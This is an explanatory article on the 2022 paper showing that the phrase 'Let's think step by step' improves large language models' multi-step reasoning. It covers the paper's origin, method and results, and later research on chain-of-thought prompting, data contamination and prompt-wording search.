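# Yutaka Matsuo and "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022)

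## The paper's origin and method

Yutaka Matsuo, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Tokyo, and four colleagues wrote a widely cited 2022 paper on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer a question by continuing the text that contains it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) showed that such a model solves many more multi-step problems when the sentence "Let's think step by step" follows the question. This addition raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

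The authors are, in order, Takeshi Kojima, Shixiang Shane Gu, Machel Reid, Matsuo and Yusuke Iwasawa. Gu worked at Google. The other four did the work at the University of Tokyo, though Reid had moved to Google by the time of publication. Kojima and colleagues released the paper in May 2022 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model to continue or answer. A zero-shot prompt contains the task without any solved examples, while a few-shot prompt starts with a few. These examples are only part of the prompt and don't retrain the model. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

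In early 2022 most researchers thought of large language models as few-shot learners. Given a handful of examples, the models did well on tasks that take a single step. They did badly on problems that need several steps, even with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and making them larger helped little.

### Few-shot-CoT

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found a way around this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The solved examples in a few-shot prompt ordinarily consist of a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought, the written reasoning steps, between the two. Kojima and colleagues later named this method Few-shot-CoT to distinguish it from their own.

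The illustration that opens the Google paper shows the difference. In the example problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the new one also gives the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). Both prompts end with a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the example with working it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

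For their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them on four sets of problems. A fifth set was multiple-choice and needed different examples, as did the commonsense and symbolic tasks. The gains were large on hard problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems on which models had done especially poorly, accuracy more than doubled for the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

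Wei and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the method did the work, by testing three altered versions of it:

- They had the model write only an equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is itself the hard part.
- They had it write a row of dots as long as the equation would have been, which gives the model extra computation with no content. Accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary prompting.
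- They put the chain of thought after the answer, so that it could call up relevant knowledge but could not feed into the result. Again accuracy barely moved.

These results suggest that the steps help because the model writes them in words and before it commits to an answer. They don't show whether a model needs to see examples of such steps. Wei and colleagues compared their method with ordinary few-shot prompting and with the best earlier results, which typically came from models given extra training on the specific task. Kojima and colleagues point out that Wei's team did not report how the models did with no examples, and the Tokyo paper addressed that gap.

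### How the idea arose

Kojima told the story in a 2024 interview, Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Behind the scenes of LLM research attracting worldwide attention*, published on the laboratory's website. He had studied international relations and then economics, worked with databases, and taught himself deep learning, the technique that underlies language models, while working. When he joined the laboratory as a doctoral student in 2020, he was an engineer at the airline Peach Aviation. His staff profile, Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Takeshi Kojima*, lists him at the airline until March 2023, the month he finished his doctorate, so he was both working there and studying when the paper came out in 2022.

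According to Kojima, he told the group's weekly online meeting about a research topic he was considering, and Iwasawa sent him related work on Slack. Reid then shared the new Few-shot-CoT paper there. Kojima says the paper shocked him and made him decide to try to get the same effect zero-shot.

Kojima first tried to plan the steps himself. He designed elaborate formats that combined several zero-shot prompts to solve one problem, but they failed one after another. With nothing else left to try, he decided to let the model break down the problem, and the phrase "Let's think step by step" came to him and worked. He took the first results to the weekly meeting, where Iwasawa found them interesting and approached Gu, and the group soon began talking about writing a paper together. Kojima says it took a month or two to write up.

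This account is one participant's memory two years after the event, on a page that ends by inviting applications to the laboratory. The English version is a rough translation that garbles the names of Reid and Gu. It places Gu at OpenAI at the time, but the paper, which is the better authority, lists Google Research. The account's timing is consistent with the dates of the research, since the Google paper appeared in January 2022 and Kojima and colleagues date nearly all their GPT-3 experiments to April and May.

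### Matsuo's part

Little is documented about Matsuo's own part in the paper. He headed the laboratory, is fourth of the five authors, and helped Kojima join the laboratory. The two first spoke in 2019, at a reception during the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in Niigata. Kojima greeted Matsuo and mentioned an interest in basic research on deep learning, and Matsuo introduced him to Iwasawa. Kojima later told Matsuo that he wanted to do a doctorate, and entered the programme through the usual examinations.

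In his account of the idea itself, Kojima describes what Reid, Iwasawa and Gu did but does not mention Matsuo. The paper's main text and acknowledgements do not include a statement of who contributed what. Matsuo may well have shaped the work through discussion or revision, but nothing in these sources shows it, and accounts that credit the phrase to him personally go beyond the evidence.

The case that Matsuo contributed indirectly is stronger. Kojima told the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab interviewer that he had the idea only because he was in that laboratory, which Matsuo led. He credited its team-based research, daily contact with people who were reading the newest papers, and more computing power than he thought most university groups could offer.

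A University of Tokyo centre named after Mohammed bin Salman and set up under a Saudi-Japanese cooperation programme funded the work. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology provided the computing infrastructure for everything except the experiments on PaLM, Google's own model. The authors thank four people for help with the PaLM experiments, including Jason Wei and Denny Zhou, who were first and last author on the paper about Few-shot-CoT, the method the Tokyo group set out to simplify.

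### Earlier uses of the idea

Kojima recalled zero-shot step-by-step prompting as an area no one had yet worked on, but the paper's discussion of related work cites a close precedent. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had argued from experiments with GPT-3 that a well-written zero-shot prompt can match or beat a few-shot one. In their view, solved examples often help the model locate a task it learned in training rather than teach it a new one, and a plain instruction can do the same. Some of their prompts, including "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," made the model break a problem into parts before giving a verdict.

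Reynolds and McDonell's sentence is very nearly the 2022 phrase, and their argument anticipates much of the later paper's thesis. But according to Kojima and colleagues, they offered it only as an example for one simple arithmetic problem and did not test it across tasks against other methods. When Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith, it scored 72.2%, against 78.7% for their own wording. The 2022 paper's contribution is therefore less the instruction itself than the claim that one fixed sentence can work across different tasks, which it tested on 12 sets of problems alongside zero-shot and few-shot baselines. An earlier zero-shot method for commonsense questions, by Shwartz and colleagues in 2020, first prompted the model for missing information, but it needed new prompts for each kind of task.

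Users of GPT-3 had found the underlying effect earlier still. The writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020, within the first weeks of public experiments with the model. Some of those users reached GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. They noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication when asked directly, but could often find the right answer if they set up a conversation in which a fictional character solved the problem step by step. Gwern adds that several groups, including academic ones, later rediscovered the trick under other names, including "chain-of-thought".

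One of these early experiments is recorded on the forum LessWrong. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a user describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers through AI Dungeon. The user first had the model propose a way to split the task, then ran two separate sessions, one to pick out the next number and one to keep the running total. It worked, though it took some retries and the model made mistakes on larger sums. A commenter remarked that in such demonstrations the human can end up doing much of the work by putting it into the prompt. The same could be said of the hand-built formats that Kojima tried and abandoned, but not of his phrase, which contains nothing about the problem being solved.

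Gwern also offers a simple explanation of why steps might help. If a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *p*ⁿ. For five steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the overall rate from about 59% to about 95%. Writing the steps down could improve the success rate per step because models like GPT-3 have no other working memory to carry results from one word to the next. Gwern speculates that these models don't show their working unasked because people rarely write that way in the text the models learn from.

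### The two calls to the model

Kojima and colleagues named their method Zero-shot-CoT. It calls the model twice for each question, first to produce the steps and then to turn them into an answer that a program can score. A few-shot prompt does not need the second call because its examples all end in the same form, such as "The answer is 11", and the model copies that form. Without examples, the model's reasoning may end in many different ways.

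In one of the paper's sample problems, a spaceship flies 0.5 light-years from Earth to Planet X, 0.1 light-years to Planet Y, and 0.1 light-years back to Earth. The task is to find the total distance. The two calls are as follows, with square brackets standing for the text of the question and of the model's steps.

| | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First call: reasoning | Q: [question] A: Let's think step by step. | The three legs of the journey in turn, then the sum 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
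| Second call: answer extraction | Q: [question] A: Let's think step by step. [steps from the first call] Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is | 0.7 light-years |

In the paper's notation, *x* is the question and *t* is the trigger phrase that starts the written steps. Together they make the first prompt, *x′*, which the model continues with text *z*. The second prompt joins *x′*, *z* and an answer phrase, in that order, and the model's continuation contains the answer. The trigger phrase is the same for every task, but the answer phrase depends on the form of the answer. For a multiple-choice question with five options, it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

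A short program then picks out the answer by a fixed rule. For arithmetic, it deletes any commas and takes the first number in the output of the second call, so "0.7 light-years" becomes 0.7. It does this even when the model gives more than one number, so "probably 375 and 376" becomes 375. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the first capital letter that matches an option. When asked what getting in shape requires, the model once answered "B, C, and D". The program took B, which was correct, although the model had not chosen a single option.

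The second call does not check the first. In another sample problem, Victor uses 0.625 of a scoop of brown sugar and 0.25 of a scoop of white, and the model has to work out how much more brown sugar he used. In the first call, the model wrote that the two amounts were the same, so the second call produced 0 instead of the correct answer, 0.375.

Ordinary zero-shot prompting, the baseline for the headline figures, uses a single call to the model. The prompt is the question followed immediately by "The answer (arabic numerals) is", and the same rule extracts the number. Both conditions used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or fragment of a word), so random sampling does not explain any difference between them. Output was limited to 128 tokens, or 256 for PaLM, which was enough for a few sentences of working.

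Because the score depends on the extraction step, Kojima and colleagues repeated the comparison with a plainer answer phrase, "The answer is" for the baseline and "Therefore, the answer is" for their method. On MultiArith, the baseline rose only from 17.7% to 22.7% and Zero-shot-CoT from 78.7% to 79.3%. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the baseline rose from 12.8% to 53.8%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should score about 50%, so the 12.8% is probably due in large part to the form of the model's answers, and Zero-shot-CoT's gain over it overstates the improvement in reasoning.

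## How much the prompt improves accuracy, and on which tasks and models

Kojima and colleagues tested their phrase on 12 sets of problems and 17 models. Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The problems fall into four groups:

- **Arithmetic:** six sets of word problems. MultiArith and GSM8K need several steps of calculation, while SingleEq and AddSub do not.
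- **Commonsense:** CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions, such as where a well-used toy car is likely to be. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.
- **Symbolic tasks:** one asks for the last letters of four names, joined together. The other is the coin-flip task, with four people.
- **Other logic:** one set asks for a date that follows from a short description, and the other asks where three objects end up after a series of swaps.

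The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy without and with "Let's think step by step". The columns are for the researchers' two answer phrases, one that names the type of answer and the plain "The answer is".

| Problem set | Ending that names the answer type (%) | Plain ending (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 22.4 → 33.5 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
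| SVAMP | 58.8 → 62.1 | 58.7 → 63.7 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 → 78.0 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
| AddSub | 72.2 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| Last letters | 0.2 → 57.6 | not run |
| Coin flip | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| Date understanding | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| Shuffled objects | 31.3 → 52.4 | 29.7 → 52.9 |

The phrase helped most on problems where each step depends on the one before. On MultiArith, the model answered 472 of 600 problems correctly with the phrase, up from 106 without it. The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, as the researchers expected for problems that need so little reasoning. They count SVAMP among the clear gains, but accuracy there rose only about 3 to 5 percentage points. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 63.1% on SVAMP with or without the phrase.

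Accuracy fell on CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues read samples and found that the model's reasoning steps were often sensible even when its final answer counted as wrong. On a question about a toy car, the model reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house and chose "house", but the answer key has "child's room".

### The effect of answer extraction

On StrategyQA, the phrase raises accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% in the first column, but that baseline is far below chance and, like the coin-flip baseline, is a poor measure of what the model knew. With the plain ending, the baseline is 54.3%, and the phrase lowers it by two points. Accuracy with the phrase is little better than chance in both cases, and the paper reports no gain on commonsense tasks.

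The coin-flip gain shrinks from 79 points to 34 with the plain ending. On date understanding, however, the plain ending lowers the baseline by 16 points, which makes the phrase look more effective. The two main arithmetic results hardly change, so they are the most reliable in the paper.

### Comparison with worked examples

The phrase did not match Few-shot-CoT, with its worked examples. The PaLM figures for the two few-shot methods come from Wei and colleagues.

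| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith (%) | text-davinci-002, GSM8K (%) | PaLM 540B, MultiArith (%) | PaLM 540B, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Few-shot, eight examples | 33.8 | 15.6 | – | 17.9 |
| Zero-shot-CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 | 66.1 | 43.0 |
| Few-shot-CoT, eight examples | 93.0 | 48.7 | – | 56.9 |

The phrase "Let's think step by step" alone did far better than eight examples without written steps, so on these problems the steps mattered more than the examples. On GSM8K, the phrase did about as well as two examples with steps, which scored 41.3%. Adding the phrase to eight examples with steps raised GSM8K accuracy to 51.5% and left MultiArith accuracy about the same.

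Worked examples also have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model commonsense examples and then asked it MultiArith problems, it scored 27.0%, compared with 78.7% with the phrase and no examples. The gap was much smaller on AQUA-RAT (31.9%, against 33.5% with the phrase), which is multiple choice like the commonsense examples. This suggests that the model relies heavily on the form of the examples, a problem that a fixed phrase avoids.

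The researchers also examined each method's errors on MultiArith, using 50 wrong answers from Zero-shot-CoT and all 42 from Few-shot-CoT. With Zero-shot-CoT, the model sometimes reached the right answer and then kept going. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly calculated that the ride cost 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36. Five of the 50 errors were of this kind, against one of the 42 with worked examples, so the examples probably help partly by showing the model where to stop. Calculation errors were more common with worked examples (11 of 42, against 4 of 50).

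Zero-shot-CoT is more accurate when the model writes many chains of thought for each problem instead of one. The researchers had PaLM write 40 chains for each GSM8K problem, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer, a technique called self-consistency. This raised accuracy from 43.0% to 70.1%. Few-shot-CoT reached 74.4% with the same technique, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 14 percentage points to 4.

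### Model size

Small models gained nothing. On MultiArith, the original GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters went from 1.5% to 2.3%, while the version with 175 billion went from 3.3% to 19.0%. OPT, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, got slightly worse. PaLM shows the same pattern on GSM8K:

- 8 billion parameters: 2.1% to 2.4%
- 62 billion parameters: 7.0% to 10.5%
- 540 billion parameters: 12.5% to 43.0%

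Training mattered as well as size. With the phrase, the accuracy of text-davinci-001, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, rose from 8.0% to 47.8% on MultiArith, a much larger gain than the biggest original GPT-3 made. The phrase also beat eight worked examples with steps, which scored 36.8% on this model. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its instruction-trained models, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of training and size.

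### Which kinds of task benefit

Kojima and colleagues presented their phrase as a prompt for many tasks, one that draws on "broad cognitive abilities" rather than a task-specific skill. The commonsense results were already some evidence against this. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the wider belief that writing out steps helps with any kind of reasoning.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and took 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from the 110 papers that reported them. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answering and 56.8% with chain of thought.

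They then ran their own tests on 20 sets of problems and 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One prompt asked for steps, in wording close to the 2022 phrase, and the other told the model to answer immediately. Average accuracy was higher with the first prompt, rising from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics and from 45.2% to 56.1% on symbolic tasks. The gain was 4.2 points on knowledge questions, 2.0 points on what they call soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries and reading comprehension), and 0.9 points on commonsense.

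Even the gain on knowledge questions was mostly due to mathematics. Much of it came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Sprague and colleagues split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the improvement.

To find out why, they split the work of solving mathematical problems into two stages. The model first wrote a short Python program as a plan for solving the problem. Then either the model answered straight away, the model worked through the program step by step, or a computer ran it. Having a plan did not explain most of the gain. Working through it step by step helped much more, and running it on a computer usually did better still. The steps therefore seem to help mainly with calculating and keeping track of intermediate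 results, which many commonsense questions don't require.

Some non-mathematical tasks do benefit. Accuracy on StrategyQA, where the 2022 gain had vanished with the plain ending, improved significantly on 10 of the 14 models. Sprague and colleagues point out that its makers designed it to reward splitting a question into parts. Of their 182 comparisons on knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, so a gain on these tasks can't be assumed.

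Their results also contradict the 2022 finding that models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters gain nothing from the prompt. Two years later, accuracy on mathematics rose from 16.0% to 47.8% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and from 15.9% to 53.5% for Qwen 2 with 7 billion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the drop in the model size needed to better methods and to fine-tuning, in which developers train models further on this kind of written reasoning.

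### Japanese and English prompts

Sprague and colleagues worked only in English. Takayama and Frank (2025), in *Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts*, compared the phrase in English and Japanese on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. For English they used MMLU, and for Japanese they used JMMLU, a partial translation of MMLU with some added Japanese subjects. Each subject had up to 150 four-option questions.

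| Model | Japanese, without → with the phrase (%) | English, without → with the phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.8 → 46.9 | 60.2 → 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6 → 33.2 | 68.2 → 25.8 |

The GPT-3.5 results fit the pattern from English-only work. The phrase lowered the overall score, though the drop in English was not statistically significant. But it raised accuracy in elementary mathematics by 24.7 points in Japanese, almost as much as the 27.8 points in English.

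The GPT-4o mini results are harder to believe, because 25.8% accuracy is about what guessing would give on questions with four options. Takayama and Frank suggest that the model already reasons in steps, so the phrase is redundant or even disruptive. But Sprague and colleagues found that writing out steps raised the same model's accuracy on MMLU from 74.8% to 79.9%.

Answer extraction is a more likely cause of the collapse. Takayama and Frank took a letter from A to D out of the model's output, and they don't describe the second call that the 2022 method relied on to get a clean final answer. A long chain of thought discusses several options and contains many stray capital letters, so a simple rule can easily pick the wrong one. Until someone repeats the test with more careful scoring, the collapse is poor evidence that the phrase harms newer models.

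### Why the phrase matters less now

The 2022 baseline prompt ended in "The answer is" or something similar, which left the model no room to write steps. The paper therefore compared writing steps with answering at once, which isn't quite the choice a user faces when deciding whether to add the phrase to a question. Having room for steps was not enough for text-davinci-002, which also had to be prompted to reason in writing. When the researchers replaced the phrase with an irrelevant sentence, the model's accuracy on MultiArith did not rise.

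Adding "Let's think step by step" makes much less difference with later chat models, which mostly write out their steps without it. According to Sprague and colleagues, developers now include so much step-by-step reasoning in the later stages of training that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 do this by default when given a reasoning problem.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much of the improvement remains. They gave GSM8K problems to three 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with no instructions and then with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's response. For comparison, they ran Few-shot-CoT with up to 16 randomly chosen examples.

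| Model | Problem only (%) | With the phrase (%) | Best Few-shot-CoT result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The phrase added 2.3 points for Mathstral, a mathematics specialist, and Qwen2.5, which had improved greatly on reasoning tests. It had added 30 points for text-davinci-002 on the same problems in 2022. Llama, the most general of the three newer models, still gained 14.1 points. The phrase now does better than human-written examples on all three, reversing the earlier ranking. Pushkin and colleagues think that such examples distract a model that already has its own way of setting out a solution.

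A problem they chose to show the difference suggests why Llama still benefits. It asks how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill, and the answer is 15 liters. Given only the problem, Mathstral worked through it in order and got it right. Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then returned to 16. Starting the response with the phrase makes the steps more likely to come before the answer, which matters because Wei and colleagues had found that steps written after the answer barely help.

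The same experiments show how much answer extraction still matters. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the example's exact format, but 86.9% on the same solutions when the researchers asked the model to state its final number. With 16 examples, the format-based score rose to 81.1%, mostly because the extra examples taught the model the format rather than improving its reasoning.

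Reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out steps before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. A user who adds "Let's think step by step" is therefore asking for something these models have already been trained to do. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, and the training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) gives a short history of these models. OpenAI designed o1-preview to spend more time thinking before it responds, but kept the thinking hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek then openly released DeepSeek-R1, which it had trained with rewards for putting its thinking in a separate, marked section.

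Researchers still ask models for step-by-step reasoning when they want control over the steps. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, has a standard mathematics prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning in the language of the problem and a final answer in a fixed format. The instruction sets the language of the reasoning and makes the answer easy to score, even if the model would have written steps without being asked.

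Gu, Tong and colleagues found in *Omanic* (2026) that the reasoning steps themselves still help recent models. The first author, Xiaojie Gu, is not the Gu of the 2022 paper, but Matsuo and Iwasawa are among the eleven authors. Their test has 967 questions that each chain together four smaller ones, at least one of them mathematical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined questions from an existing set with new ones it wrote from a database of facts, and human reviewers checked and corrected the results. One example asks which political party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida* a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees a group of seven can form. The four answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

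The team compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting on four commercial models. On questions with four answer options, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 70.8% for GPT-5.4, from 55.4% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 44.9% to 72.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 49.0% to 72.1% for Qwen3-Max. Because the comparison was between answering with and without reasoning steps, these results don't show that a user who adds the phrase to an ordinary question would see similar gains. Results varied more when the models had to write the answer themselves and match the expected wording exactly. Qwen3-Max rose from 17.8% to 36.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 20.7% to 14.8%.

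Gu and colleagues also asked the models each of the four smaller questions separately. When a model could answer all four, a chain of thought raised its accuracy on the full question by 21.9 points on average. When it got three wrong, the gain disappeared. Writing out steps helped the models combine facts they had, but did not make up for missing ones.

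## Whether the prompt brings out reasoning the model already had

Kojima and colleagues concluded that "Let's think step by step" does not give a model a new ability. In their view, large models can already reason in several steps, and the phrase brings this out, an effect known as elicitation. Their argument has four premises:

- The prompt contains no solved examples, so the model can't have learned a method from it.
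- Nobody had specially trained the models for multi-step reasoning.
- The same phrase helps with unrelated tasks, so it does not depend on a trick for one of them.
- Only phrases that invite reasoning help, so the gain doesn't come from adding just any text.

The prompt contains no examples, and its five words can't explain how to solve a word problem. The claim that it works on unrelated tasks holds for arithmetic and symbolic puzzles, but the commonsense results showed that it doesn't hold for every kind of question. The premises about the prompt's wording and the model's training are harder to assess.

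The test with mismatched examples suggested that a model uses worked examples mostly to pick up the form of the answer. If examples taught a general method of reasoning, commonsense examples should have helped more on MultiArith, where the model scored 27.0% with them and 88.2% with arithmetic examples. The test can't settle this, because commonsense examples end in a letter and MultiArith answers are numbers, so a model that copied the wrong form could fail even if it reasoned well.

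### The wording of the phrase

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002, which scored 17.7% with none.

| Type | Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invites reasoning | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| | First, | 77.3 |
| | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
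| | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| | Let's think | 57.5 |
| | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
| | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
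| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

Every phrase that encourages reasoning more than doubled the baseline score, and none of the others raised it by much more than a point. One of the misleading phrases is a poor control, though, because it tells the model to reach an incorrect answer, so a model that reasoned well and followed the instruction would also score badly.

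Meaning alone doesn't explain the differences among the successful phrases. "First," doesn't mention thinking, yet it scored within 1.4 points of the best phrase, while "Let's think" scored 21 points below the best. "First," makes an ordered account the natural continuation. One word can't teach arithmetic, so this result fits the argument that the prompt brings out reasoning the model already had. But it also suggests that the phrase works as much by opening a familiar kind of text as by giving an instruction.

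The comparison used the same 600 problems as the main result, and Kojima and colleagues don't describe any separate data for choosing the phrase. Picking the best of several phrases on the test problems inflates its score, because part of its lead may be luck. The effect must be small here, since the winner beat "First," by only eight problems and even the weakest of the nine reasoning phrases gained 28 points. The winner also worked on GSM8K and with PaLM, which weren't part of this comparison. The overlap is therefore a reason to doubt that this wording is the best one, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the phrase helps.

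### Better phrases found by automatic search

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) took this up in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They had the model write solutions with the original phrase, kept those with correct answers, and searched for an opening, beginning with "Let's", that made these solutions most probable. The phrase they found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and then gave the aim of getting the right answer. It raised accuracy by 3.3 points on MultiArith, to 82.0%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K, to 43.0%. The search used the same suite of tasks as Kojima and colleagues' paper, so selection may account for some of these small gains too.

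Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, kept the two kinds of data apart. Their method, OPRO, shows a language model earlier phrases with their scores and asks it for a better one, over and over. They scored candidates on a small part of GSM8K's training problems and then ran the winners on its test problems. The model answering the problems was PaLM 2-L, a successor to PaLM:

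- "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.": 80.2%
- "Break this down.": 79.9%
- "Let's think step by step.": 71.8%
- Zhou and colleagues' phrase: 58.8%
- No phrase: 34.0%

Small changes in wording had large effects. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, 22 points below the original phrase despite its similar meaning. The ranking of the phrases also depended on the model. With text-bison, which Google had trained to follow instructions, Zhou and colleagues' phrase scored 65.6%, the original 64.4%, and no phrase 56.8%.

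*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the search on five other models. The new phrases beat "Let's think step by step" by between 5 and 6 points on two models and did worse on the other three, by 11 points on the largest Llama 2 model. The 2022 phrase was therefore a good choice, but many phrases can start step-by-step reasoning, and which works best depends on the model.

### What the models had already learned

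Kojima and colleagues admit that they didn't know what was in the training data, because OpenAI and Google had not published the details. They argue that memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the phrase also helped the original GPT-3 and PaLM, on arithmetic and other tasks. They add that OpenAI's description of its instruction-trained models shows no special preparation for multi-step reasoning.

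Neither reply is conclusive. The largest original GPT-3 gained 16 points on MultiArith, compared with 61 for text-davinci-002, so OpenAI's later training probably contributed a great deal, whatever its purpose. OpenAI also had not explicitly confirmed that text-davinci-002 was one of the models it described. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same model, say they assume it was.

Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the gain, because a model that had memorised them could have given them without the phrase. Memorised worked solutions are a more plausible explanation, since the phrase might prompt the model to recite one. MultiArith dates from 2015, so its problems could have been in the training data. GSM8K's problems are less likely to have been, because Kojima and colleagues give June 2021 as the cut-off for text-davinci-002's fine-tuning data, and OpenAI published GSM8K later that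 year. But OpenAI also made the model and could have used the problems before publishing them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested memorisation directly by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without language models to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. When the team mixed one new problem with four from GSM8K, other annotators picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved the new problems at about the same rate as the GSM8K problems.

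Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, and every model solved some new problems. Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, still solved more than half. These tests used five worked examples instead of the 2022 phrase, so they don't rule out memorisation by text-davinci-002. But they make it implausible that models solve school arithmetic mostly by reciting memorised answers.

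### Steps without any prompt

More direct evidence for elicitation comes from Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. They gave models only the question, with no examples and no added phrase. They started an answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the most probable one, and used greedy decoding for the rest.

In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, but every second glass is 60% of that price. The model's most probable response was "$60.00", which is wrong. When it started from the tenth most probable opening, it wrote out the full calculation and reached the correct answer, 64 dollars. The gap in probability between the model's final answer and the next most likely one was also much larger when it had written out the steps. Wang and Zhou used this gap to choose among the ten responses without knowing the correct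 answer.

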